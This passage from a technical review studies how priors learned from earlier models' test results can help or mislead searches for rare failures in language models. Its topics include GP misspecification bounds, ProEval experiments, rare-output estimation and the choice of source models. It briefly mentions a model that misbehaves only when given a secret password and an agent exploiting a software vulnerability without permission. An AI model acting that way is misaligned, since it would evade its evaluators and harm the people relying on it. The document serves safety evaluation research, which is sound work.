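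Contradictory results do not make the GP less certain. Suppose four source models have answered questions A, B, C and D. Two of them failed A, B and D, while the other two passed all three. One model from each pair failed C. Every question has a prior mean of 0.5 and a sample variance of 0.333. A, B and D are perfectly correlated, and C is uncorrelated with them. The noise variance is 0.1.

| Results on the target | Mean at D | Variance at D | Variance at C |
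|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Fails A | 0.88 | 0.077 | 0.333 |
| Fails A, passes B | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.333 |

The two results cancel out, and the prediction for D returns to its starting value. Their disagreement is also evidence that the target's scores on these questions aren't correlated, in which case neither result helps predict D. But the variance formula doesn't include the scores, so the variance at D falls just as much as it would have if the results had agreed. The standard deviation is now 0.21, and the true score, whether 0 or 1, is 2.4 standard deviations from the estimate.

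This false certainty leads the search to favor C over D. With β = 2, the upper confidence bound is 1.65 at C and 0.92 at D, and the level-set rule also ranks C higher. If another hundred questions had the same pattern of source scores as D, two tests would have moved all of them behind C. The conflict does show up in the likelihood, since the prior gives about a 2.5% chance of a difference this large between A and B, but a search that keeps its kernel fixed, as HyperBO does, doesn't use that information.

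### Too little variance and too much

Under the level-set rule, a wrong prior variance changes which untested inputs count as candidates. An untested input is a candidate only if its learned mean is at least λ − βσ, where σ is the prior standard deviation. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, the minimum mean is 0.3 when σ is 0.1 and zero when σ is 0.25.

Suppose a failing input has a learned mean of 0.1 and is a candidate at σ = 0.25 but not at σ = 0.1. GP variances only fall as results come in, so at σ = 0.1 the search will consider this input only if an unexpected result on a correlated input raises its mean. An evaluator who underestimates the variance can therefore stop exploring before the first test. This mistake is realistic because a flexible mean fitted to only two source models leaves residuals with half the true variance.

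At σ = 0.25 and above, every input with a non-negative mean is a candidate. The rule then chooses by variance alone, so the learned mean has no influence on the first test, and the source runs lose much of their benefit.

The upper confidence bound is less sensitive to excess variance at the start. If all untested inputs have the same prior variance, they get the same bonus, so the search still begins at the input with the highest learned mean. After a failure, excess variance can change which input is tested next. In the A, B and C example from the first section, with the original prior variance of 0.09, the search went from a failure at A to B, the other wording. With a variance of 0.9 and the same correlations, the upper confidence bound is 2.00 for C and 1.96 for B, so the search goes to C, the unrelated prompt.

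If the prior overestimates the variance, the search loses roughly the savings that the source runs could have provided. Underestimating the variance is more serious for rare failures, because the search can end with a failing input still excluded, and nothing in the results shows that it was missed.

### How much a slightly wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz and colleagues' main result bounds how much a wrong prior can worsen the performance of Thompson sampling. This method draws one sample from the posterior and tests the input that is the worst failure in that sample, so the probability that it tests a given input equals the posterior probability that this input is the worst failure.

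They measure the error in the prior by total-variation distance, ε, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For scores between 0 and 1 and a search of T tests (they write H),

expected loss ≤ 2T²ε

The loss is the difference in total score between a search that uses the wrong prior and the same search with the correct one. With pass/fail scores, it is the difference in the expected number of failed tests, including repeated failures.

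The proof compares the two searches one test at a time. Given the same results so far, their probabilities of choosing any particular next input differ by at most the distance between their posteriors. Averaged over the results that the correct prior would produce, that distance is at most 2ε. Over T tests, the chance that the wrong prior changes the course of the search is therefore at most 2Tε. Such a change can lower the total score by at most T, because no test can score more than 1, so the expected loss in total score is at most 2T²ε.

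For 50 tests and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most five failures. For 500 tests with the same ε, the formula gives 500, which is no better than the obvious limit of one failure per test. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2T), where T is the number of tests.

The squared term is unavoidable for the worst priors. Simchowitz and colleagues show that some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about T²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound, when the pool is much larger than T and ε is much smaller than 1/T. Kveton and colleagues had found the same squared dependence when they analysed MetaTS, but it may be avoidable for the simpler priors that MetaTS assumes.

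With enough data, a Bayesian search that starts from a wrong prior will still find the true score function, as long as the prior assigns it even a little probability. But an evaluator with 50 tests may use them all long before that happens.

The bound, multiplied by n, also holds for methods that base each choice on n draws from the posterior. This includes a rule that simulates the result of a test before choosing it, but for a pool of 1,000 inputs n is then at least 5,000. The bound does not cover the upper-confidence-bound rule or the level-set rule, because an arbitrarily small change in the prior can switch their choice from one input to another, so no fixed n applies.

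### A small distance can hide a failure

Suppose one target in 1,000 has a particular dangerous fault, and the learned prior is correct except that it gives this fault zero probability. The total-variation distance between the learned and true priors is then 0.001. Thompson sampling never draws a score function that contains the fault, so it tests the affected inputs only by accident. Over 50 tests, the average loss is at most 0.05 failures, because the search loses nothing on 999 of every 1,000 targets and at most 50 failures on the other. On that one target, the search can miss the fault entirely, but an average over targets doesn't show this, and neither do the regret bounds.

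Total-variation distance can also be large when the wrong prior would barely harm the search. For example, if the scores of 1,000 unrelated inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the learned mean is off by 0.03 at each input, the distance is 0.89, even though errors of this size would change few of the search's decisions. If every true score is exactly 0 or 1, as with pass/fail scores, the distance is 1 however good the source runs are, because a GP gives zero probability to the set of functions that take only those two values.

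Learning a prior to a small ε takes many source tasks. For normally distributed scores on a pool of M inputs, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a number proportional to

(M⁴ + M³ log(1/δ)) / ε²

is sufficient, where δ is the allowed chance of missing the target accuracy. If the evaluator knows the covariance, M² replaces M⁴. Doubling the length of the search requires an ε four times smaller to keep the same bound on the loss, and therefore 16 times as many source tasks. Their procedure uses only two random tests per task, so an evaluator with complete benchmark results for each source model should need fewer.

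### Failures that the kernel cannot represent

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study one fixed score function instead of an average over targets. They assume that the evaluator knows the kernel and that the kernel is only approximately right. A kernel defines a class of functions, built from weighted sums of the curves k(·, x), with a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. The assumption is that some function in this class, with norm at most B, is within ξ of the true score at every input. (They write ξ as ε.)

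Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on cumulative regret is

B√(ρ_T T) + ρ_T√T + ξT√ρ_T

where ρ_T is the information gain from the previous section. Dividing by T gives the average loss per test. If ρ_T grows slowly enough, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but the third becomes ξ√ρ_T and never shrinks. More tests do not remove the penalty for a kernel that cannot represent the score function.

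This separates a wrong mean from a wrong kernel. The GP has to represent the difference between the score function and the learned mean. If the mean's error varies smoothly across inputs, that difference has a larger norm, so B rises but ξ need not, and the bound allows the search to recover. An error that varies too sharply for the kernel raises ξ and impairs the search for as long as it runs.

A wrong prior harms the search by shifting the posterior mean. After t tests, errors of up to ξ in the scores can shift the mean at an input by as much as ξ√t/s posterior standard deviations. For ξ = 0.05, s = 0.1 and t = 100, that is five standard deviations. Bogunovic and Krause's first algorithm adds ξ√t/s to β, so the evaluator must know ξ. If ξ is unknown, the usual proof for the upper confidence bound fails because it contains a term that depends on the uncertainty at x⋆, the worst failure,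 and the search may never test near x⋆ to reduce that uncertainty.

The second algorithm does not need ξ. In each batch, it repeatedly tests the most uncertain remaining input. It then discards inputs whose values appear too low and restarts from the prior with a batch twice as long. It may discard x⋆, but it provably keeps an input with nearly the same value and achieves the same rate.

They also show that some penalty is unavoidable, using an example that closely resembles a rare failure. The score is ξ at a single point in a continuous space and zero everywhere else. With probability one, any search tests only points that score zero and loses ξ on every test. In a finite pool of prompts, the search would eventually reach the failing one, but the results on the other prompts would not help find it.

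Pass/fail scores can make ξ very large. If the kernel treats two wordings as almost identical and the target fails only one, a smooth function has to give them nearly the same score, so it must be wrong by almost 0.5 on at least one of them. One such pair in the pool is enough, because ξ is the largest error over all inputs. A much larger B would let the function change abruptly between the two wordings, but it would also increase the first term of the bound.

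The two theories therefore allow different kinds of error. Simchowitz and colleagues allow any change to the prior that moves little probability, and they compare the search with one that has the correct prior. Bogunovic and Krause allow a wrong score at every input if each error is small, and they compare the search with the worst failure that exists. A severe failure that few targets have fits the first assumption but can violate the second. Evaluators need a guarantee like Bogunovic and Krause's, which applies to the model under test, but its assumption is least plausible for isolated failures. They leave bounds for misspecified GP priors to future work.

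### Negative transfer in ProEval

The ProEval experiments show how large these errors can be on language models, although most measure the estimated failure rate rather than the search. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues built priors for GSM8K from every possible pair of source models. The worst pairs gave errors up to 100 times those of the best, partly because the best errors were so small, and the best pair depended on the target. In a related figure, errors were above 0.10 when the prior included Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and below 0.01 for well-matched models.

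Using only two source models makes the test unusually harsh. With score features, the prior mean is 0 for a question both models passed and 1 for a question both failed. The prior variance is 0 in both cases, so no test result can change the prediction. The GP can learn only which of the two models the target resembles more, using the questions on which they disagreed. The experiment shows that source selection matters with two models, but the same factor of 100 may not apply with 15.

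Large errors also occurred with more source models. The table shows the error on GSM8K with Gemma 3 12B as the target and a budget of about 13 tests. Random sampling without a prior had an error of 0.063.

| Prior | Selected tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score features | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| Tuned prompt features | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| Raw prompt features | 0.014 | 0.149 |

Score features did almost five times worse than random sampling, and choosing the tests at random did not help, so the fault was in the prior. The version of the estimate that rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 was off by 34.3 percentage points. Most other models failed about 4% of these questions, so the prior almost certainly underestimated Gemma 3 12B's failure rate, in which case the true rate was at least 34.3%. If it was close to that minimum, ProEval's estimate was about 4.5%, roughly what one would have guessed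 from a typical source model without running any tests.

The prompt-feature priors gave every question some variance, which may explain why they recovered better. Their errors of 0.014 come from single runs and seem partly due to luck, since both priors did worse than random sampling when the tests were random. Even with random tests, their errors were less than half those of score features.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, score features did worse than random sampling on DICES, GSM8K, MMLU law and SVAMP, four of the seven benchmarks. Tuned prompt features produced the most extreme result for this model. After seven selected tests on SVAMP, the error was 0.488, and the rounded version had an error of 0.831. Predicting that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails all 700 problems would give an error of 0.831 if its true failure rate were 17%, a rate that fits the other estimates. Most likely, the kernel spread a few failures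 across the whole benchmark. With random tests, the same prior had an average error of only 0.032, so the result depended heavily on which seven problems the search selected.

Across all 16 target models and their benchmarks, score features with selected tests had a higher error than random sampling in 23 of 140 comparisons, and by more than three percentage points in 11 of those. The affected targets include both old and recent models. For Gemini 3 Flash on DICES, the error was 0.184, compared with 0.060 for random sampling.

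It is also hard to tell from a model's general profile whether transfer will harm the estimate. When Huang and colleagues grouped the models by their SVAMP results, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-32B fell outside the main cluster. Yet for Qwen3-32B, score features beat random sampling on all seven benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B, the average error over nine benchmarks was 0.103 with score features and 0.104 with random sampling, so the very large error on GSM8K is not visible in the average.

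### From estimation errors to missed failures

A prior can misestimate the failure rate and still guide the search well. If it puts every question's failure probability 30 percentage points too low, the ranking of the questions is still correct, so an upper confidence bound would start with the questions most likely to fail. A prior can also predict the overall rate almost perfectly, because the models it came from fail as often as the target, but rank the target's own failures last.

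The closest evidence on search in ProEval is a comparison of raw prompt features with features that Huang and colleagues tuned on source runs. In tests of topic-guided generation on Gemini 2.5 Flash with GSM8K-style questions, the failure rate was about 11 percentage points lower with the tuned features than with the raw ones. If each rate comes from 300 independent tests, the difference is about three standard errors.

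On the other four targets (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5), tuned features instead did better than raw ones with topic guidance on both types of question, by 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Differences that small could be due to chance. The larger loss on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that training on source runs can make a search find fewer failures, but tuning changes both the mean and the kernel, so it is unclear from this comparison which was wrong.

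## Failures that the earlier runs did not contain

Test results can gradually correct a wrong prior, but only at inputs where the prior has some variance. With score features, the prior has no variance at an input that every source model passed, so the search would not test that input or learn from a failure there. This is a serious weakness in a search for rare failures, which are often missing from the source runs.

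### When every source model passed

For ProEval's score features, Huang and colleagues use the average of the N source scores yᵢ(x) as the prior mean μ(x) and their sample covariance as the kernel:

k(x, x′) = (1/(N−1)) Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − μ(x)) (yᵢ(x′) − μ(x′))

If all N models passed x, every yᵢ(x) is 0, and so is μ(x). Each term in the covariance sum then has a factor of 0, so the prior variance k(x, x) and the covariance between x and every other input are also 0. The posterior mean at x is μ(x) plus a product whose first factor, k(x, X), is all zeros, so it stays at 0 whatever the target model does on other inputs. Even a failure at x itself doesn't change it, because the GP treats the whole result as noise.

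μₜ(x) + β σₜ(x) is 0 for any β, so it never reaches λ and the level-set rule never selects x. The rule for estimating the failure rate gives no reason to select x either, because testing x would not reduce the estimate's variance. The estimate counts x as a certain pass. This may partly explain ProEval's large error for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, where the model failed often but the estimate stayed close to the typical source model's failure rate.

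A single failure among the source models makes a large difference. If one of 16 models failed x, the mean is 1/16 = 0.0625. The squared deviations from that mean sum to 0.9375, and dividing by 15 gives a variance of 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the level-set rule admits x once β reaches (0.5 − 0.0625)/0.25 = 1.75.

The search can easily miss failures among the inputs that only one particular source model failed. These inputs have identical score features, so the prior treats them as perfectly correlated. With β = 2 and a noise variance of 0.01, one pass on any of them lowers the upper confidence bound for the rest from 0.56 to 0.19, and the search drops them all.

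Adding source models can also make a single failure count for less. If exactly one of N models failed an input, the input's mean is 1/N and its standard deviation is 1/√N, so β must be at least √N/2 − 1/√N. This minimum is 1.75 for 16 models and 4.9 for 100.

Suppose each of 16 source models independently fails an input with probability 1%. The chance that all 16 pass is 0.99¹⁶, so about 85% of such inputs show no failure. An evaluator would need 299 source models to see at least one failure on 95% of these inputs. The share with no failures is higher if the models tend to fail together. It is also higher if the evaluator uses only the source models that most resemble the target, reaching 97% with three models.

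Huang and colleagues' evidence for shared failures leaves out inputs that no model failed. Their covariance plots for five language models include only questions with non-zero variance. If each model failed about 4% of GSM8K, which seems to be a typical rate, all five would have passed at least 80% of its questions, and those questions would have zero variance.

Prompt features with a Matérn kernel avoid the zero variance, since every input starts with the same variance v. But they can cause a similar problem if the encoder closely imitates score features. Inputs that all the source models passed would then have φ(x) close to zero, because the d encoder outputs for each input would be almost equal. These inputs would lie at nearly the same point, so the kernel would treat them as almost perfectly correlated. With v = 0.09 and a noise variance of 0.01, a pass on one would reduce the standard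 deviation for all of them from 0.30 to about 0.09. At β = 2 and λ = 0.5, with a prior mean of 0, that one pass would exclude the whole group.

### Failures that developers have repaired

Conversely, the prior may direct the search to inputs that the source models failed but that the developer has since worked hardest to fix. Developers train models on known failures. For language models, this argument rests on how developers work, not on a measured comparison of successive versions, and it is easy to overstate.

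Suppose an earlier version failed on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Evaluators found 40 of these failures, and the developer repaired 36 of those. Of the 40 inputs, 10% still fail, compared with 0.6% of the other inputs. Repairs would have to succeed more than 99.4% of the time before failures became rarer among the 40 than among the rest. But the 40 inputs contain only four of the 64 remaining failures, so a search that concentrates on them will probably find a failure quickly and then miss most of the others.

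A repair can also make the kernel inaccurate. If the developer trains the model on one wording of a jailbreak but another wording still works, a pass on the first lowers the estimated chance of failure on the second. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against the failures found by one search method generally gives weak protection against those found by another, so many variants may remain unrepaired.

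In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated agents by replaying old failures. One type of agent drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. For each type, they trained five agents and replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. They compared this with random testing and with a network that predicts failures. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range over the five agents in brackets.

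| Agent | Random testing | Replay | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, old failures were a useful guide even though training had fixed almost all of them. The median search took about a tenth as many episodes as random testing. For one of the five agents, however, no old failure recurred, so the evaluators had to go back to random testing. The driving result is less informative because fewer than 20 of the old failures were on tracks that could occur in the test, and the agents passed all of them.

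On the humanoid, the failure predictor needed about 300 times fewer episodes than replay, although both used results from the same training runs. The agents had mostly learned to handle the exact positions from which they had fallen, but they still fell from similar ones. Provided its features can capture this similarity, a prior that learns what kind of input causes failures is therefore favoured over one that stores individual inputs.

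### Learning from weaker systems

Weaker systems can supply the failures that the prior lacks. The humanoid agents trained for about 300,000 episodes, and the median final agent failed once in 110,000 episodes. A predictor trained on 300,000 episodes of that final agent would have about three failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues instead used episodes from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often, and episodes in which they had added random noise to its actions.

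The predictor is a neural network that estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition x and a description θ of the agent's stage of training and the amount of noise. To search for a failure, the evaluator draws many random starting conditions, sets θ to describe the final agent, and tests the agent on the condition with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent passes, the evaluator repeats the process with a new set.

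The method works best if the true chance of failure has the form g(x)h(θ), where g describes how difficult the starting condition is and h describes how weak the agent is. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor can learn g from about a thousandth as many episodes. It doesn't need an accurate h, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order.

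For individual agents, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the searches were 27 and 61 times faster. For the humanoid, the evaluators normally took the starting condition with the highest predicted chance of failure out of 10,000. The median search took 173 episodes when they chose from 1,000 conditions, 33 with the usual 10,000, and 11 with 100,000. The highest predictions were therefore a good guide to failures, since relying on them more heavily would otherwise have made the search worse.

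A predictor that finds one failure quickly may still miss other kinds. Estimating the overall failure rate is a harder test, because the evaluator needs to sample all the important failures. To estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random testing. These reductions are substantial, but much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

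The method relies on the weaker agents failing in related ways. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, tested cases where the failures were related to different degrees. In their driving simulation, a car with a blind spot had to yield to a crossing pedestrian, and a second program learned pedestrian movements that led to a collision. Over ten versions of the car, the blind spot narrowed from 30° to 6° but kept the same direction, so each version's blind spot lay inside the previous version's.

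Corso and Kochenderfer combined what the second program had learned on earlier versions with a new component trained from scratch, weighting each according to the current situation. On some versions, this method needed less than a tenth as many training steps as a fresh search. A simpler method, which retrained only the last layer of the previous version's network, generally did worse by the end than a fresh search. Starting from the old solution helped at first, but retraining one layer wasn't enough to learn failures that the old solution didn't already contain.

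The combined method had more trouble with systems that differed in kind. In one set of simple grid environments, where the systems had similar ability but the positions of walls and rewards varied, it took more steps than starting from scratch. Adding learned transformations of the earlier solutions' inputs and outputs cut the steps to as little as half those of a fresh search. The favourable result in the driving test also depends on the test's design, because a shrinking blind spot creates no new failures. A repair that moved the blind spot to the other side of the car would have been a harder test.

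For language models, adding weaker sources would reduce the blind spot in score features. Suppose each of the 16 original models has a 1% chance of failing an input, and four weaker models each have a 30% chance. Adding the weaker models lowers the chance that every source passes from 85% to 20%. But weak models can distort estimates of a strong target's failure rate, as Gemma 3 12B did when Huang and colleagues used it as a source. Their source selection would exclude it for many targets, even though models like it may provide the only recorded examples of a rare failure. Giving the prior a description of each model's strength, as Uesato and colleagues did, would let it learn which inputs are difficult without assuming that the target fails as often as the weaker sources.

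Weaker models are also a poor guide to failures that require abilities they lack. An agent that can't find a software vulnerability will never exploit one without permission. A prior learned from such agents would classify the task as safe, and adding data from more of them would strengthen that error. Earlier checkpoints of the same model can have this problem too, even though they share its training data and design.

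### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because only a few inputs cause it, even if the model fails reliably on those inputs. It can also be rare because an input that usually produces a safe reply occasionally produces a harmful one. A single failure in the source runs could be of either kind.

For their discovery experiments, Huang and colleagues set the target's temperature to 0, which removes the random choice between words. Repeating a prompt should then give the same reply, so the evaluator has to find another prompt. At higher temperatures, repeating a prompt can reveal a failure. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that sampling more replies, and more varied ones, to the same prompts exposed more unsafe replies.

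Evaluators can sometimes measure these probabilities without waiting for the target to fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling replies from a less safe model and weighting each one by how much less likely the target is to produce it. For example, a harmful reply that is 10,000 times less likely from the target counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Like the failure predictor, this method uses data from a system that fails more often, and it works only if that system produces the same harmful replies as the target.

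Repeated sampling also changes what the GP should treat as noise. Let pᵢ be the probability that source model i fails at a given input, and let ȳᵢ be its average score over n samples. The variance of these averages across models is

Var(ȳᵢ) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1−pᵢ)]/n

The kernel should represent the first term, which measures real differences between models. The second term is sampling noise, and an evaluator can't separate the two with only one sample per model. Suppose all 16 source models have the same 1% chance of failing on an input. There is still a 15% chance that at least one of the sampled scores is a failure. If exactly one model fails, the score-feature prior gives the input a standard deviation of 0.25, so a chance failure is counted as evidence that this model differs from the others.

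A single noise variance s² also fits averages poorly. The standard deviation of an average of 100 samples is 5 percentage points when the failure probability is 50%, but only about 1 point when it is 1%. The evaluator can replace s²I in the posterior formulas with a diagonal matrix containing a separate noise variance for each tested input. But if all 100 samples pass, putting the observed rate of 0 into p(1−p)/n gives a noise variance of 0, even though a failure probability of up to about 3% remains plausible. One correction is to add half a failure and half a pass before calculating the rate, which gives an estimate of about 0.5%.

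Repeats use up tests that could cover other prompts. Suppose some prompts have a 10% chance of causing a failure on each sample, and the evaluator doesn't know which ones. Sampling 100 prompts once each reveals a failure on an average of 10% of the vulnerable prompts among them. Sampling ten prompts ten times each raises that to 65%, but covers only a tenth as many prompts. The first approach finds about 1.5 times as many vulnerable prompts on average. On the target, repeats make more sense once the search has found a promising prompt. Repeats in source runs could improve the prior for many later searches, since the evaluator can reuse the results.

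### Using near-failures

Graded scores let the prior learn from inputs that all the source models passed. Suppose four models have failure probabilities of 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3% on a prompt. If the evaluator samples each model once, there is a 96% chance that all four pass and the score features record no failures. If the evaluator uses the probabilities themselves, the prior has a positive mean and variance.

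Raw probabilities would still make this prompt look almost identical to one with a failure probability of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use the transformation

ψ = −log(−log p)

which spreads out small probabilities. On this scale, the four source scores have a mean of −1.62 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If the evaluator defines a failure as an elicitation probability of at least 10%, the level-set rule admits the prompt once β reaches about 2.7. For a threshold of 1%, it takes only 0.3, and for 50%, about 6.8. The graded prior removes the blind spot, but whether the search then tests the prompt depends on how severe a failure the evaluator is looking for.

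Wu and Hilton studied an extreme case with small language models of one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a random input would make the model choose a particular word or word fragment, when that probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for random testing to find most of these events. They checked the estimates against more than four billion random samples.

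The models almost never chose the target word, but on every input they gave it a score, called a logit, that shows how close they came to choosing it. The two methods that performed best used this score to find inputs that made the word more likely, then corrected their estimates for how unusual those inputs were. A third method split the model's internal activity into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and recombined them to simulate more than four billion samples without searching for failures. It did worse than the two search methods but better than random testing.

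The simplest method fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target word's logit and the highest logit, and it barely improved on a constant guess. GPs may have the same problem, because they also use normal distributions to predict how likely an untested input is to cross a threshold. A graded GP may rank inputs well but badly misjudge the probability of an extreme result.

Jones and colleagues found the same weakness in forecasts of misuse. They tried to predict how often a prompt's elicitation probability would exceed a threshold that few or no prompts in the evaluation set had reached. Forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the transformed scores were typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000, while those from their own method, which uses only the ten highest scores, were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. Their method is better suited to forecasting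 the worst case, while a GP can suggest which prompt to test next. An evaluator could use the forecast to decide whether to continue a search that has found only passes.

The forecasts can also help direct a search. In 223 simulated decisions, Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a stronger model that wrote fewer test prompts and a cheaper one that wrote more. Their choices were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options' elicitation probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the choices based on forecasts were right 79% of the time.

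Neither work learned from the graded scores of other models, so neither directly tests a transferred prior. Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of severe resource consumption for ten open-weight and two frontier models, and found that it varied substantially between models and between prompt distributions. This suggests caution about transferring the level of risk. A source model's near-failures may therefore be more useful for deciding where to look than for predicting how often the target will fail.

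Graded scores also take more work to obtain. In their most realistic misuse test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Most of their experiments used the model's internal probability of a fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes only one run per prompt. However, the evaluator needs access to those probabilities, and the test can miss harmful replies with different wording. Wu and Hilton's best methods need even more access, because they calculate how changes to the input would affect the logits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also adaptively searches the model's internal activity.

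Some failures have no near-failures to learn from. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that inputs with similar outputs have nothing recognisable in common. Treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of how often a particular output occurs, but no practical search will find an input that produces it. A model that misbehaves only when given a secret password would be similarly hard to test if almost-correct passwords had no effect.

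### A minimum variance for unseen failures

When the source runs contain only passes and no graded scores, the evaluator can add variance directly. One way is to combine the score-feature kernel with a second kernel based on prompt features:

k′(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + v₀ κ(x, x′)

Here κ is the correlation between two prompts, computed from their embeddings, and v₀ is the minimum variance. An input that every source model passed now has a standard deviation of √v₀. If the target model fails on it, the estimates for similar prompts also rise. Adding v₀ to each input's variance independently would also remove the zero variance, but a failure on that input would then not change the estimates for others.

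With a prior mean of 0, the level-set rule admits inputs that no source model failed when v₀ is at least (λ/β)², which is 0.0625 for λ = 0.5 and β = 2. But the rule then tests the candidate with the largest variance. At that value of v₀, an input that one of 16 source models failed gets another 0.0625 from the score features, so it starts at 0.125 and the search will generally test it first. If the pool has 1,500 inputs with at least one source failure, a budget of 100 tests may run out before the search reaches any input without one.

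The evaluator could instead add the second kernel only to inputs that all the source models passed. With the same λ and β, the search would then start with these inputs if v₀ were slightly above 0.0625 and exclude them if it were slightly below. The evaluator can't use the scores on these inputs to choose v₀, because they are all passes.

The rest of the source data can provide an estimate of how many inputs the target will fail that all N source models passed. When one source model is held out, its new failures are the inputs that it failed but all the others passed. The average number of new failures over all choices of held-out model is n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of inputs that exactly one of the N models failed. If the target resembles the sources, n₁/N is also a reasonable estimate of its new failures. Dividing this estimate by the number of inputs that all N models passed gives the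 target's approximate failure rate on those inputs.

If each of 16 models independently has a 1% chance of failing on each of 10,000 inputs, about 1,376 inputs have exactly one failure and 8,515 have none. The estimate is 86 new failures, or 1% of the inputs with none, which matches the true rate. To give each input with no failures a 1% chance of reaching λ = 0.5, a normal prior with mean 0 needs a standard deviation of about 0.21. The level-set rule then admits these inputs only if β is at least 2.33. At β = 2, it requires a failure probability of at least 2.3%, so it excludes them even though the prior is now realistic.

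This calculation uses failures that were new to the other source models, so it underestimates the risk if the target has a kind of failure that none of them could have. It also treats all inputs with no recorded failures alike, but an input that no model has answered should have a wider prior than one that 16 models have passed.

Uesato and colleagues included this distinction in their predictor for the humanoid. For a new starting condition, the predictor finds the 32 most similar past ones, gives each a weight wᵢ that falls with distance, and calculates

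predicted failure probability = (b + the sum of wᵢ over past failures) / (2b + the sum of all wᵢ)

where b is a constant learned during training. If b is 0.1 and all 32 neighbours are almost identical passes, the prediction is 0.3%. If they are so distant that their weights add up to only 0.1, it rises to 33%, and with no similar cases at all it approaches 50%. The predictor can therefore rank an unfamiliar condition above a familiar one that earlier agents handled safely. In a search over prompts, the same formula could send many tests to strange but harmless text, so the evaluator would need to limit the pool to inputs that could plausibly occur.

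## Detecting and limiting harmful transfer

An evaluator can guard against a misleading prior before testing by leaving out source models that behave differently from the target. This uses no tests, but the evaluator must already know something about the target. During testing, the evaluator can compare the target's results with the prior's predictions and rely less on the source runs when the two disagree. This works for any target, but a disagreement becomes clear only after the search has used part of its test budget.

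### Choosing source models before testing

By default, ProEval builds its prior only from models that make errors similar to the target's. Huang and colleagues take each model's scores on the individual questions of the reference benchmarks (every benchmark except the one under test). They compress these scores with principal component analysis, which reduced thousands of scores to about 12 numbers while preserving 95% of the variation between models. They then sort the models into clusters by fitting a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the models as draws from several normal distributions. The source models are the other members of the target's cluster.

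With only 13 to 15 models per benchmark, the clusters are poorly determined unless the fit restricts the covariances, because a single normal distribution in 12 dimensions has 12 means and 78 variances and covariances to estimate. The method also requires the target's results on other benchmarks.

An experiment compared clustering with several alternatives on 78 cases, each pairing a target model with one of six benchmarks. The table shows the error in the estimated failure rate after 20 tests, using score features.

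| Source models | Cases answered | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the target | 78 | 0.0277 | 0.0131 |
| All, if the best rank correlation is at least 0.7 | 36 | 0.0170 | 0.0120 |
| The target's cluster | 78 | 0.0394 | 0.0125 |
| The target's cluster, if it supplies at least three | 61 | 0.0274 | 0.0109 |
| Highest rank correlation with the target | 78 | 0.0482 | 0.0162 |
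| Smallest distance from the target | 78 | 0.0526 | 0.0152 |
| Highest likelihood | 78 | 0.0660 | 0.0158 |
| "Random" baseline | 78 | 0.0408 | 0.0316 |

The rank-correlation method picks the models whose scores on individual questions rise and fall most closely with the target's. The distance method compares the compressed scores, after scaling each direction by how much models vary along it. The likelihood method fits a normal distribution to the other models and picks the candidates most typical of it. It therefore doesn't take the target into account and picks almost the same sources every time, which may explain why it did worst.

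On the same 78 cases, clustering had a slightly lower median error than using every source model, but its mean error was 42% higher because it made much larger errors in a few cases. The three methods that picked a fixed number of sources did even worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to having too few sources for a stable prior when the selection is wrong.

### What abstention changes

ProEval's remedy is to abstain when the target's cluster supplies fewer than three source models, which happened in 17 of the 78 cases. The mean error then falls from 0.0394 to 0.0274, and Huang and colleagues recommend this version as the best overall. But abstention doesn't make any estimate more accurate. It only removes cases from the average. The mean clustering error in the refused cases must have been

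(78 × 0.0394 − 61 × 0.0274) / 17 ≈ 0.082

or about 8 percentage points, three times the error in the cases it kept. The rule is therefore good at recognising where clustering fails.

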